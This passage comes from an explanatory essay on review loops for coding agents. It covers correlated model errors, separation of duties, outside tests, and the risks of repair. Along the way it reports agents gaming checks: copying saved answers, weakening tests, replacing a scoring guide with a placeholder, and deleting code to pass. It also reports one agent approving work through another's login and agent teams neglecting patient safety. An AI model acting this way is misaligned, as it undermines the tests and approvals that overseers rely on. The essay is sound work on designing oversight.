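More distant models share fewer errors in every row, so the third premise holds in that sense. But much of the correlation remains, and model family made almost no difference on the harder questions. The last row comes closest to the choice between fresh-context and cross-model review, because it compares one model's repeated attempts with attempts by different models. The other rows compare related models, which already differ somewhat, so they probably understate the effect of changing models. Some of the remaining correlation may come from questions that are hard for all models or have a wrong answer in the key.

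Language models' forecasting errors are more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct answer to those 17. A critic might still spot a flaw in a solution to a problem it can't solve, so the 5.2% is not a strict limit on what review can achieve.

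In other cases, the models' knowledge differs enough to be useful, if the builder can tell which model to trust. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so another model had the correct answer to most of the questions the best model got wrong. Yet a majority vote reached only 84.3%, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Catching the best model's errors would mean trusting a dissenting critic over a generator that is usually right, which risks rejecting correct answers.

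### How good the other critic has to be

The conclusion that another model catches more errors assumes that the other model is about as able as the author. In the earlier example, the author is wrong in 10% of cases. Using Gorbett and colleagues' correlations as a rough guide, a critic from the same family with blind spots on 20% of cases would miss the author's errors in 6.3% of all cases. An equally good critic from another family would miss them in 5.1%, about a fifth fewer. But if the critic from another family had blind spots on 30% of cases, it would miss them in 6.6%, and the builder would do better with the same-family critic.

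The experiment showed the same pattern. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. A second type of probe reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different ones. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two groups. Whether two models share a developer is therefore a poor guide to how well they complement each other. These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

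A builder can keep the first critic and add a second that uses a different model. The benefit then depends on how much their findings overlap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings when the same model wrote both, and 37% to 46% when different models did. The lower overlap fits the third premise, but it could also occur because one model reports more than the other.

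A different critic also has different gaps in its knowledge. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms from cross-model reviews to such gaps. In 136 of them, the critic flagged features or tools as nonexistent, most likely because it had not learned about them. A repairer that acts on these false alarms could remove working code.

Further critics add less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. To estimate how many independent judges would carry the same information, Kohli used the formula

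effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes by the same formula, yet the panel did better than any one of them alone. A panel of correlated judges can therefore still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, adding a judge from a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. Choosing critics for a panel still requires tests with known answers, because their agreement can't show whether they are all right or all wrong.

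Using a different model as the critic also doesn't correct mistakes in the specification. If the weather station's owner had mistakenly asked for a mean of 0 on days without readings, a critic from any developer could pass the function because it matched that request.

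## The case for dividing authority, as organizations do

Finding an error is of little use if nobody has the power to stop the faulty work from going through. A repairer can ignore a good critique, weaken the test that exposed the fault, or declare the work finished. Advocates of dividing authority want no single party to be able to do all three. They borrow the idea from accounting and computer security, where organizations restrict what each employee can do alone, however skilled or honest.

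Accountants distinguish four functions: authorizing a transaction, holding the money or goods, keeping the records, and *reconciliation*, which means comparing the records with what is there. Ideally, a different person performs each one. Then nobody can steal undetected without at least one other person's help, and a mistake survives only if one person makes it and another fails to catch it.

### One payment

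Suppose the weather station orders a sensor for $900. The manager approves the order, a clerk pays the supplier, a bookkeeper records the purchase, and an accountant later compares the bank statement with the approved orders. If the clerk types $9,000 by mistake, the accountant should notice. If the clerk gets 1% of payments wrong and the accountant misses 10% of errors, 0.1% of payments are wrong without anyone noticing, assuming the clerk's errors are no harder to spot than others.

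A dishonest employee who held all four functions could invent a supplier, approve its invoice, send the money to a private account and record the purchase of a sensor. The books would match the bank statement. When different people hold these functions, the clerk can still send money to the wrong account, but no approved order will match the payment. To hide the theft, the clerk would need the accountant's help or a way to edit the file of approved orders.

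The station has divided power between the clerk and the accountant, so the accountant doesn't have to be better than the clerk at making payments or think differently. Supporters of cross-model review, by contrast, want a critic that knows different things from the generator.

### How the rule entered computing

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing secure systems. One, *separation of privilege*, holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Another, *least privilege*, gives every program and user only the access that the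 job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a careful second look.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney drew on business practice in their paper *A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy*. They treated separation of duties, in which a company divides a process into steps and has a different person perform each one, as a way to keep the company's data consistent with the real things it describes. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

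In 2001 Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, worked out how software could enforce the rule. In their example, a stock controller requests goods, a buyer writes the purchase order and an accountant checks that there is money for it. Orders above 10,000 then need the approval of the accounts payable manager, while the buyer sends smaller ones straight to the supplier. (A buyer could presumably avoid the manager by splitting a large order in two, and an agent could do the same to a code change if small changes need no approval.)

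Botha and Eloff distinguish two ways to enforce the separation. *Static* separation permanently forbids a combination of roles, so an auditor can never also be the accounts payable manager. This is simple but can be too restrictive for a small company. *Dynamic* separation applies to one case at a time. A manager may write one purchase order and approve another, but may not approve an order he wrote. His permissions also change with the task, so while he is acting as a buyer, the system lets him create an order but not approve one.

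Static and dynamic separation both apply to coding agents. A builder who never gives an agent's account permission to merge is using static separation. A rule that an agent may review any pull request except its own is dynamic, and so is GitHub's rule that approval from the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the current US federal catalog of security controls, includes separation of duties as control AC-5, which the August 2025 update did not revise. The control requires an organization to identify which duties need separating and then set access rights to match. In one of NIST's examples, people who administer access rights should not also administer the audit of those rights. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so looking at each system on its own is not enough.

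### Dividing power in the loop

Under this rule, the critic in a generator-critic-repairer loop can report a fault but cannot edit the work, and the repairer can edit the work but cannot change the check. Neither can accept the result. A critic that edits the work will be judging its own text in the next round. A repairer with access to the weather station's tests could change the expected answer for readings of −5 and 5 from 0 to `None`, and the faulty function would pass. If either could accept the result, it could end the loop with a known fault uncorrected.

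Many pipelines in use break at least one of these rules. Bugbot finds faults and repairs them, and the Codex agents in OpenAI's million-line project wrote the tests, made the repairs and often merged the result.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system called PROCTOR that follows the rule more closely. It improves the prompts of agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. It does so by running a prompt on a set of cases, studying the failures and changing the prompt. Four components share the work:

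| Component | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reads the prompt and the failed training cases, and diagnoses the cause | Propose new prompt text |
| Optimizer (the repairer) | Drafts a small change based on the diagnosis | Run a test, see how the tests work or apply its own change |
| Teacher | Approves or rejects the draft by reading it | Write or apply a change |
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests and applies approved changes | Apply a change that failed a mechanical check or that the Teacher rejected |

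Wahi does not let the critic propose text, because a model that does both jobs may invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it was already going to make. All the components run on models from one family, at two levels of capability. Wahi writes that the components that propose changes differ from the one that grades them in authority rather than competence, which is the same point accountants make about the clerk.

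Mechanical checks run before the Teacher, and the Teacher cannot override them. They limit the size of a change, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the agent's output will keep its format. After applying a change, the orchestrator reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Wahi added these limits after early runs in which agents meant to analyze contracts could read files in their workspace. Some found saved results containing the expected answers, copied them, and passed all 47 cases. In a clean workspace without tools, the same agent passed 68.1%. The restriction made the score a meaningful measure of the agent's ability to read contracts, though it didn't improve that ability.

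Over roughly 50 rounds of changes, PROCTOR's checks rejected or reversed 13:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had approved all six.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two added more examples than the mechanical check allowed. The optimizer's own instructions permitted up to three examples, while the check permitted one, so these rejections may say more about the mismatch than about the changes.
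- One replaced a scoring guide with a placeholder. Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught this one.
- One came with a pass on a deliberately impossible test case, which showed that the agent had seen the answers.

These counts are weak evidence for dividing the roles. The six reversals came from rerunning the cases, which a builder could also do with a single model that held every role. Separation does, however, prevent the optimizer from changing the cases or skipping the rerun.

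PROCTOR also concentrates a lot of power in its orchestrator, an agent that runs the tests, keeps the records and applies the changes. An accountant would want to split these duties. Wahi defends the arrangement as a single point where mechanical checks can control every important action. That works only as long as the orchestrator cannot get around the checks.

Separation also does not stop one component from learning to satisfy another. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better or just better suited to this Teacher.

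Extra roles can add little computation. In one run on 100 cases, the critic, optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 0.03% of the total. Running the test cases used about 45 million.

### Power over the rule itself

Restricting access to the work is not enough if someone can change the restriction. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on.

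The startup that Manji studied failed at the second step because its agents' account could edit the approval rule. A builder who wants to divide authority in a coding pipeline therefore has to protect the tests, the files that run them, the approval settings and the accounts that can edit any of these.

The startup's rule also counted accounts rather than parties, so an agent could give the second approval through the technical lead's login. To handle such cases, an administrator of Botha and Eloff's system can mark two users as *conflicting*, meaning that they may gain by conspiring, and the system then treats them as one. In a demonstration with three managers, Tom wrote a purchase order. Neither he nor his brother Dick could approve it, but Harry could. A pipeline that followed this rule would treat an agent and any login it can use as the same user.

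### Whether a second person prevents corruption

Many organizations rely on the *four-eyes principle*, which requires two people to take part in a sensitive decision. Economists have tested it in laboratory games where volunteers can offer or accept bribes, and the results have been discouraging.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) added the principle to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behavior increased. In the messages that team members exchanged before deciding, the wish to maximize profit dominated and crowded out altruistic arguments. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt, both when offering bribes and when taking them.

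Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the side offering the bribe. The principle made no difference when participants played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In the experiments by Schikora and by Bühren and colleagues, people decided together, whereas the weather station's accountant examines a payment the clerk has already made and gains nothing if the clerk steals. The experiments are therefore a warning against one version of the control, in which two people decide jointly and both would profit from a bad decision. Botha and Eloff's treatment of Tom and Dick addresses the same danger. In a coding pipeline, the closest equivalent is training that rewards both the generator and the critic when the critic approves the work.

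Bribery games also don't show whether a second person catches honest mistakes. The participants know what a bribe is, and the games measure whether they choose it. But a critic in a loop usually fails by missing the fault.

### When everyone relies on someone else

Adding a checker can make everyone less careful. In the payment example, the clerk made mistakes in 1% of payments and the accountant missed a tenth of those mistakes. Suppose the clerk relies on the accountant and makes mistakes in 3% of payments, while the accountant relies on the clerk and misses 40% of the mistakes. Then 1.2% of payments are wrong without anyone noticing, more than the 1% that a careful clerk would get wrong with no accountant.

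Psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for a related effect, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents. They gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and handed each to a coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

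One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the 95% target, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else.

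Teams let more patients die than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The other programming task involved a news recommender, with a tradeoff between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap on it was only 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a team is safe on another.

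#### What the agents did differently

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent. Coders tended to stay within their assigned part, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone.

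A statistical analysis suggests that this behavior explains most of the gap on the sepsis task. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams across the models, but the difference fell to 3.9 points and was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem. On the recommender task, the same behavior consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

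One weakness of the sepsis result is that the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have searched more closely for neglect in the runs that went badly. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring a word-for-word quotation as evidence for each behavior the model recorded.

#### Adding reviewers and adding an owner

None of six review setups reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. The researchers gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, had the coders review one another, or had the manager review everything, and they tested each arrangement with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In every version, a coder could not finish a part until the reviewer approved it. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably bring teams up to that level either.

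Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both, teams matched the single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, they came within a few points of it for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

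The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. Testing, noticing and fixing explained 76% of the improvement from the safety lead but only 6% of that from the document. The document probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making them any more likely to look at the whole.

These results suggest that approval rules are not enough. Reviewers could block each part, but the finished program could still be unsafe because nobody was responsible for the whole. An organization can make the same mistake with payments if one person checks the amount, another checks the supplier, and nobody asks whether the company should be buying the goods.

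They also fit poorly with a strict division of power, because the safety lead could edit any file in the project. One agent therefore looked for faults, repaired them and judged whether the whole was safe. Under a strict separation, the lead could reject the finished program but would leave the repairs to the coders. The researchers did not test that version on the programming tasks. In a further experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an ethics lead outside the chain of command had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

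The experiment compares teams with single agents on a choice between two goals. It shows that a pipeline can have many reviewers and still need someone to be responsible for the result. It doesn't measure how many programming errors a critic misses or show that a generator becomes careless because it expects a review.

### Where the analogy with people fails

Separation of duties is mainly a defense against people who know they are doing wrong. NIST describes its separation-of-duties control, AC-5, as protection against abuse of privileges and malicious acts by one person acting alone. Botha and Eloff include errors as well as fraud, but the control works differently on each. A clerk may decide not to steal because the accountant would notice, but a clerk who mistypes an amount is unaware of the mistake, so the accountant has to catch it.

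Most faults in a model's code are probably more like the mistyped amount. Removing a critic's power to edit does not improve its recall. If the weather station's critic treats a zero total as meaning no readings, it will pass the faulty function whether or not it can edit the code.

People also have to find each other, agree and keep a secret to collude. Two sessions of the same model can make the same wrong decision without communicating, because they share the same weights. Botha and Eloff count two brothers, Tom and Dick, as one user because they might conspire. There is a stronger reason to count two sessions of one model as one user when the error comes from the weights.

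A second session still protects against failures that arise in only one conversation. For example, a generator might follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page that the critic never reads. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of deception in mind, and the two sessions act as separate keys here because the instruction reaches only one of them.

Access restrictions work regardless of how similar the models are. A repairer that cannot edit the tests cannot weaken them, whether it is confused, badly instructed or trying to cheat. This is the best argument for dividing authority even in a pipeline that uses one model throughout.

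A researcher could also test the argument without changing the model by running the same loop twice, once with a repairer that can edit the tests and once with a repairer that cannot, and scoring both sets of programs on hidden tests. If access matters, the repairer that can edit the tests should pass more of the visible tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. If the two loops perform alike on both, the repairer was not misusing its access, and neither the critic nor the visible tests can detect the remaining errors.

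## The case for relying on outside checks

Stopping a repairer from editing the tests helps only if the tests are good. Supporters of outside checks therefore think a builder should put most of the effort into obtaining good tests and worry much less about which model writes, criticizes or repairs. No model's opinion can change the result of running a test. The faulty weather-station repair will fail a test that requires a result of 0 for readings of −5 and 5, no matter how well the repairer explains the change or how many critics have approved it.

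If the position is right, a model's review should add little when it has no outside evidence to draw on. The result of a reliable check, even without an explanation, should help even when the model that made the mistake also repairs it.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when coding agents work for a long time without a check. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive change requests, with each chain drawn from the history of one of 140 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers had already made these changes and written tests for them. A language model wrote the requests from those tests, which the agents could not see.

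An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. It can run the program and write its own tests, and it submits when it believes the request is done. Hidden tests then run, but the agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passes. A submission that fails the hidden tests for its own request is a *silent miss*. A chain of requests is complete if the final code passes all of the chain's hidden tests.

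Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time on the developers' code, but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39%.

Much of this drop comes from failure rates compounding over many requests. If an agent had a 95% chance of success on each request, independent of the others, it would complete 20 requests without a failure about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents got through a whole chain without missing a request or breaking an earlier test in 39% of attempts. The figure for completed chains is higher because later work sometimes repaired an earlier mistake.

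To test whether an unnoticed mistake also damages later work, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same follow-up requests on two starting points, the model's own earlier code and the developers' code. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests. When the earlier work had passed its hidden tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of 1 percentage point. When the earlier work contained a mistake the agent hadn't noticed, they did much worse on their own code.

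| Model | Failed the next request on the developers' code | Failed it after a silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. An uncaught mistake makes the next one more likely, so a check is more useful early in a project than at the end.

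### Tests and reviews by the agents themselves

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether the models could do better as reviewers. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations without knowing who had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong one came with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Reviewers could run the code and write tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

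| Reviewer | Wrong code it accepted | Correct code it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected nearly 60% of the wrong code, but it also rejected 58% of the correct code, so its rejections were almost no help in telling the two apart. Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models, and it still accepted about three quarters of the wrong code.

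Three of the reviewers, all GPT models, rejected other models' code much more often than their own, whether or not the code was correct. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations and 45% to 61% of other models'. Their stricter treatment of other models' wrong code is therefore a weaker argument for cross-model review than it would be if they had not also rejected more correct code.

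The sample was hard because most of the wrong implementations had been tested by their authors before submission. Some failed only because they broke something that an earlier request had added, which is difficult to see in a review of the current request. The hidden tests are also imperfect. Cuadron and Gupta had models examine 4,787 failures, which the models attributed in 795 cases (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. A reviewer who accepts such code has not clearly made a mistake. But even if 17% of the "wrong" implementations in the review experiment were of this kind, a perfect reviewer would have scored about 92%, far above any of the models' scores.

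### One message from outside

In the repair experiment, whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent received a message that verification had failed and an instruction to fix the code, but no description of what was wrong. The same model then made one repair attempt in a new conversation before moving on to the next request.

Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. In a related test with three models, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message did not help, so the improvement came from telling the model that something was wrong.

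This is the best evidence for the position, because the model that made the mistake also repaired it, and no critic explained anything. However, the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test at some point rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the new conversation, in which the repairer has to figure out how the code works before changing it.

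A more specific message helped agents repair more of their misses. In a version where the agent kept its original conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one bare message and about 47% when the message also named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the repair rate to 54% for GPT-5.6 and 59% for Kimi K3, with little improvement after the fourth round.

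Telling the agent which tests failed can also make its repairs riskier. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked in new conversations, this information raised the share of misses it repaired from 16.8% to 44.5%. But the share of repair attempts that broke a passing test also rose, from 7.2% to 12.0%, probably because the agent changed more code.

The check can reject some correct work with little effect on completion. The researchers ran 100 chains with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in which the message sometimes arrived after correct work. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting every second one removed most of the gain. In principle, a model critic that rarely rejects correct work could therefore replace the test as the sender of the message. But the reviewers in the earlier experiment that rarely rejected correct code also accepted 77% to 95% of the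 wrong code, so they would seldom have sent the message when it was needed.

These gains are close to the upper limit for one such message, because the hidden tests that triggered it also decided the score. A team's own tests would miss some of the errors. Running a hidden test suite cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, but that excludes the work of writing the tests, which the projects' developers had done years before. Most new requests come without tests.

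### When a model writes the test

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, have a model write the missing test. They evaluated their system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. It works as follows:

1. A test agent reads the problem report and the faulty code, and writes a test for the behavior the report asks for. It never sees a proposed repair.
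2. A harness, the program that runs the agents and the tests, tries the test on the faulty code. The test must fail there, since the problem is still present. The test agent has up to five tries.
3. The harness freezes the first test that fails properly. If there is none, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to scoring.
4. A repair agent writes a patch from the report. The harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs the frozen test.
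5. If the patch passes, the harness submits it. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It may change only the source code and never sees the text of the test. It can also submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong.
6. The benchmark's hidden tests decide whether the final patch solves the problem.

One case from the web framework Django closely resembles the weather-station error. The first patch was meant to check the type of an argument, but it did so only if Python treated the argument as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch didn't check it. The frozen test failed, and the repair agent changed the condition to `is not None`, which also covers an empty list.

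The table shows the share of problems solved with tests from different sources. Qwen-3.5-35B, an open model, made all the repairs, both before and after it was trained for the role. The second column gives the share of problems for which the test writer produced a *valid* test, meaning one that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Solved, original repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
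|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agent did worse with tests from the original Qwen model than with no tests. The harness can confirm that a test fails on the faulty code, but not that it fails for the right reason. Suppose the test agent for the weather station writes a test that wrongly expects a mean of 0 on a day without readings. The draft crashes on that day, so the test fails and the harness freezes the test. If the repairer then correctly makes the code return `None`, the code still fails the test, which pushes the repairer to return 0 instead. Freezing a bad test makes the harm worse because nobody can correct the test during the repair.

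The best result without outside help, 72.6%, is 11.4 points above the original model without tests. Most of that gain came from training the repair agent, which solved 68.3% without a test. Adding the trained test agent contributed the other 4.3 points. The complete system uses more computation to write tests and revise patches, and Tao and colleagues did not compare it with a baseline given the same amount. Extra attempts by the trained repair agent might have produced some of the same improvement. The experiments also varied who wrote the test but not whether the repairer could edit it, so they don't show how much freezing the test contributed.

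#### Whether the roles are secondary

A separate run with GPT-5.6 supports the idea that it matters little whether different models fill the roles. GPT-5.6 wrote the tests in one session and made the repairs in another, and its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. That 4.2-point gain is about what the original Qwen model got from GPT-5.6's tests.

But Qwen lost 3.9 points with its own tests and gained 4.1 with tests written by GPT-5.6, so it matters a lot which model writes the tests. Supporters of outside checks can fairly reply that they don't count a bad test as evidence, but that narrows their position. Running a test produces a fact, but the answer the test expects is an opinion about what the user wanted, so when a model supplies that answer, the result still depends partly on the model's judgment.

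Cuadron and Gupta found that this judgment can be poor even in strong models. When four models wrote whole test suites from the written requests alone, the suites passed the developers' correct code only 30% to 56% of the time, and GPT-5.6's did worst. GPT-5.6 did much better in ExecCritic, where it wrote one focused test and had to show that the test failed on the faulty code. A whole suite offers more chances for error, since one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program.

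A single test, however, covers little. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 improved from 61.6% to only 62.3% with its own tests, but to 73.4% with the benchmark's tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because its problems involve more separate behaviors. Each problem has about 14 relevant hidden tests on average, compared with 3 in SWE-bench Verified, while the test agent focuses on one behavior.

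### Passing a check by deleting the code

A repairer can also pass a check in a way the check's author never intended. If the check requires only that the weather station's program never divide by zero, the repairer can pass it by deleting `mean_temperature`.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often coding agents do this, using 25 pull requests containing 31 planted defects and another 5 with none. Most of the defects broke a project rule that the code does not reveal, such as a ban on importing web code into the part of a program that handles data. Three Claude models each worked on every pull request ten times. In five runs, they worked alone, with an instruction to review the change and fix any problems. In the other five, they had findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's employer. The findings covered where a rule was broken and what the repair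 should achieve.

A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature that the pull request added. CodeAssure also reports deleted files, and Wynter repeated the experiment with that function switched off. The last three columns give the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the defect by removing the feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Removed, alone | Removed, findings without deletion check | Removed, findings with deletion check |
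|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The checker's findings helped most where the agents lacked information. When the code itself showed the defect, the agents repaired it without the findings in 44 of 45 runs. When the defect broke a rule about the project's structure or process, they repaired it in 37 of 135 runs without the findings and 121 of 135 with them (both counts include some repairs that don't compile). A review by GitHub's Copilot, which also lacked the checker's rules, made no significant difference.

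This is good evidence that outside information helps, but weaker evidence that it has to come from a mechanical check. CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the kinds of rule the planted defects broke, while the agents working alone had to infer many of those rules. The study did not include a model critic with the same list of rules. The agents that received findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt.

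The deletions show why the wording of a check matters. Counting every repair that removed the defect as a success would have given Fable, working alone, a success rate of 80% instead of 45%. Reporting deleted files prevented most of the removals, but in 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file and deleted the code inside it that validated incoming data. These repairs satisfied both the project rule and the deletion check, even though the feature no longer did what it was meant to do. A test of the feature's behavior would have caught these cases, but no one had written one.

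An incomplete report can also make an agent less thorough. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Working alone, it had repaired the whole problem every time.

CodeAssure was also useful when it found nothing to fix. On the five pull requests without defects, agents working alone changed or deleted code in 66 of 75 runs. Agents given CodeAssure's clean result left the code alone in all 75. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since an agent told to review a change and fix any problems may assume there are some.

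### What is left for critics

Passing every test in BOBA-Bench doesn't show that code is readable, ready for use or what the user wanted. An essay or a visual design may have no test to run. For such work a builder has to rely on a person's or a model's judgment, and the 53% result is a poor guide to how good that judgment will be, because it comes from code whose errors the author's tests had already missed. In Wynter's study, the same kind of model found nearly every defect that was visible in the code.

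Critics are also useful where tests exist, because running a test cannot show whether it matches the request. ExecCritic leaves part of this judgment to the repair agent by allowing it to submit a patch that fails the frozen test. A critic might catch a wrong expectation earlier by comparing the test with the problem report before the harness freezes the test, though Tao and colleagues did not try this.

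When a critic suspects an error in a program, it can often write a test for it. For example, a critic that doubts the line `if not total` can write a test with readings of −5 and 5, which sum to zero. The test shows whether the doubt is justified, whereas the repairer may misread or ignore a comment. The harness can also rerun the test after every later repair.

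## How often repairs introduce new errors, and when repair still pays

On BOBA-Bench, telling agents that the code had failed helped them complete more chains of requests, but they also broke more tests that had been passing. Any repair step can both help and harm. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the repairer fixes wrong drafts, how often it spoils right ones, and how many of each it receives. A repairer that improves a weak generator's work can therefore make a strong generator's work worse.

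### The arithmetic of one repair step

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, scores each output as right or wrong before a step and scores the same outputs again afterwards. Let p be the share that is right at the start. The correction rate, c, applies only to the wrong outputs, so the step gains (1 − p) × c. The corruption rate, γ, applies only to the right outputs, so the step loses p × γ. Therefore

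change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × γ

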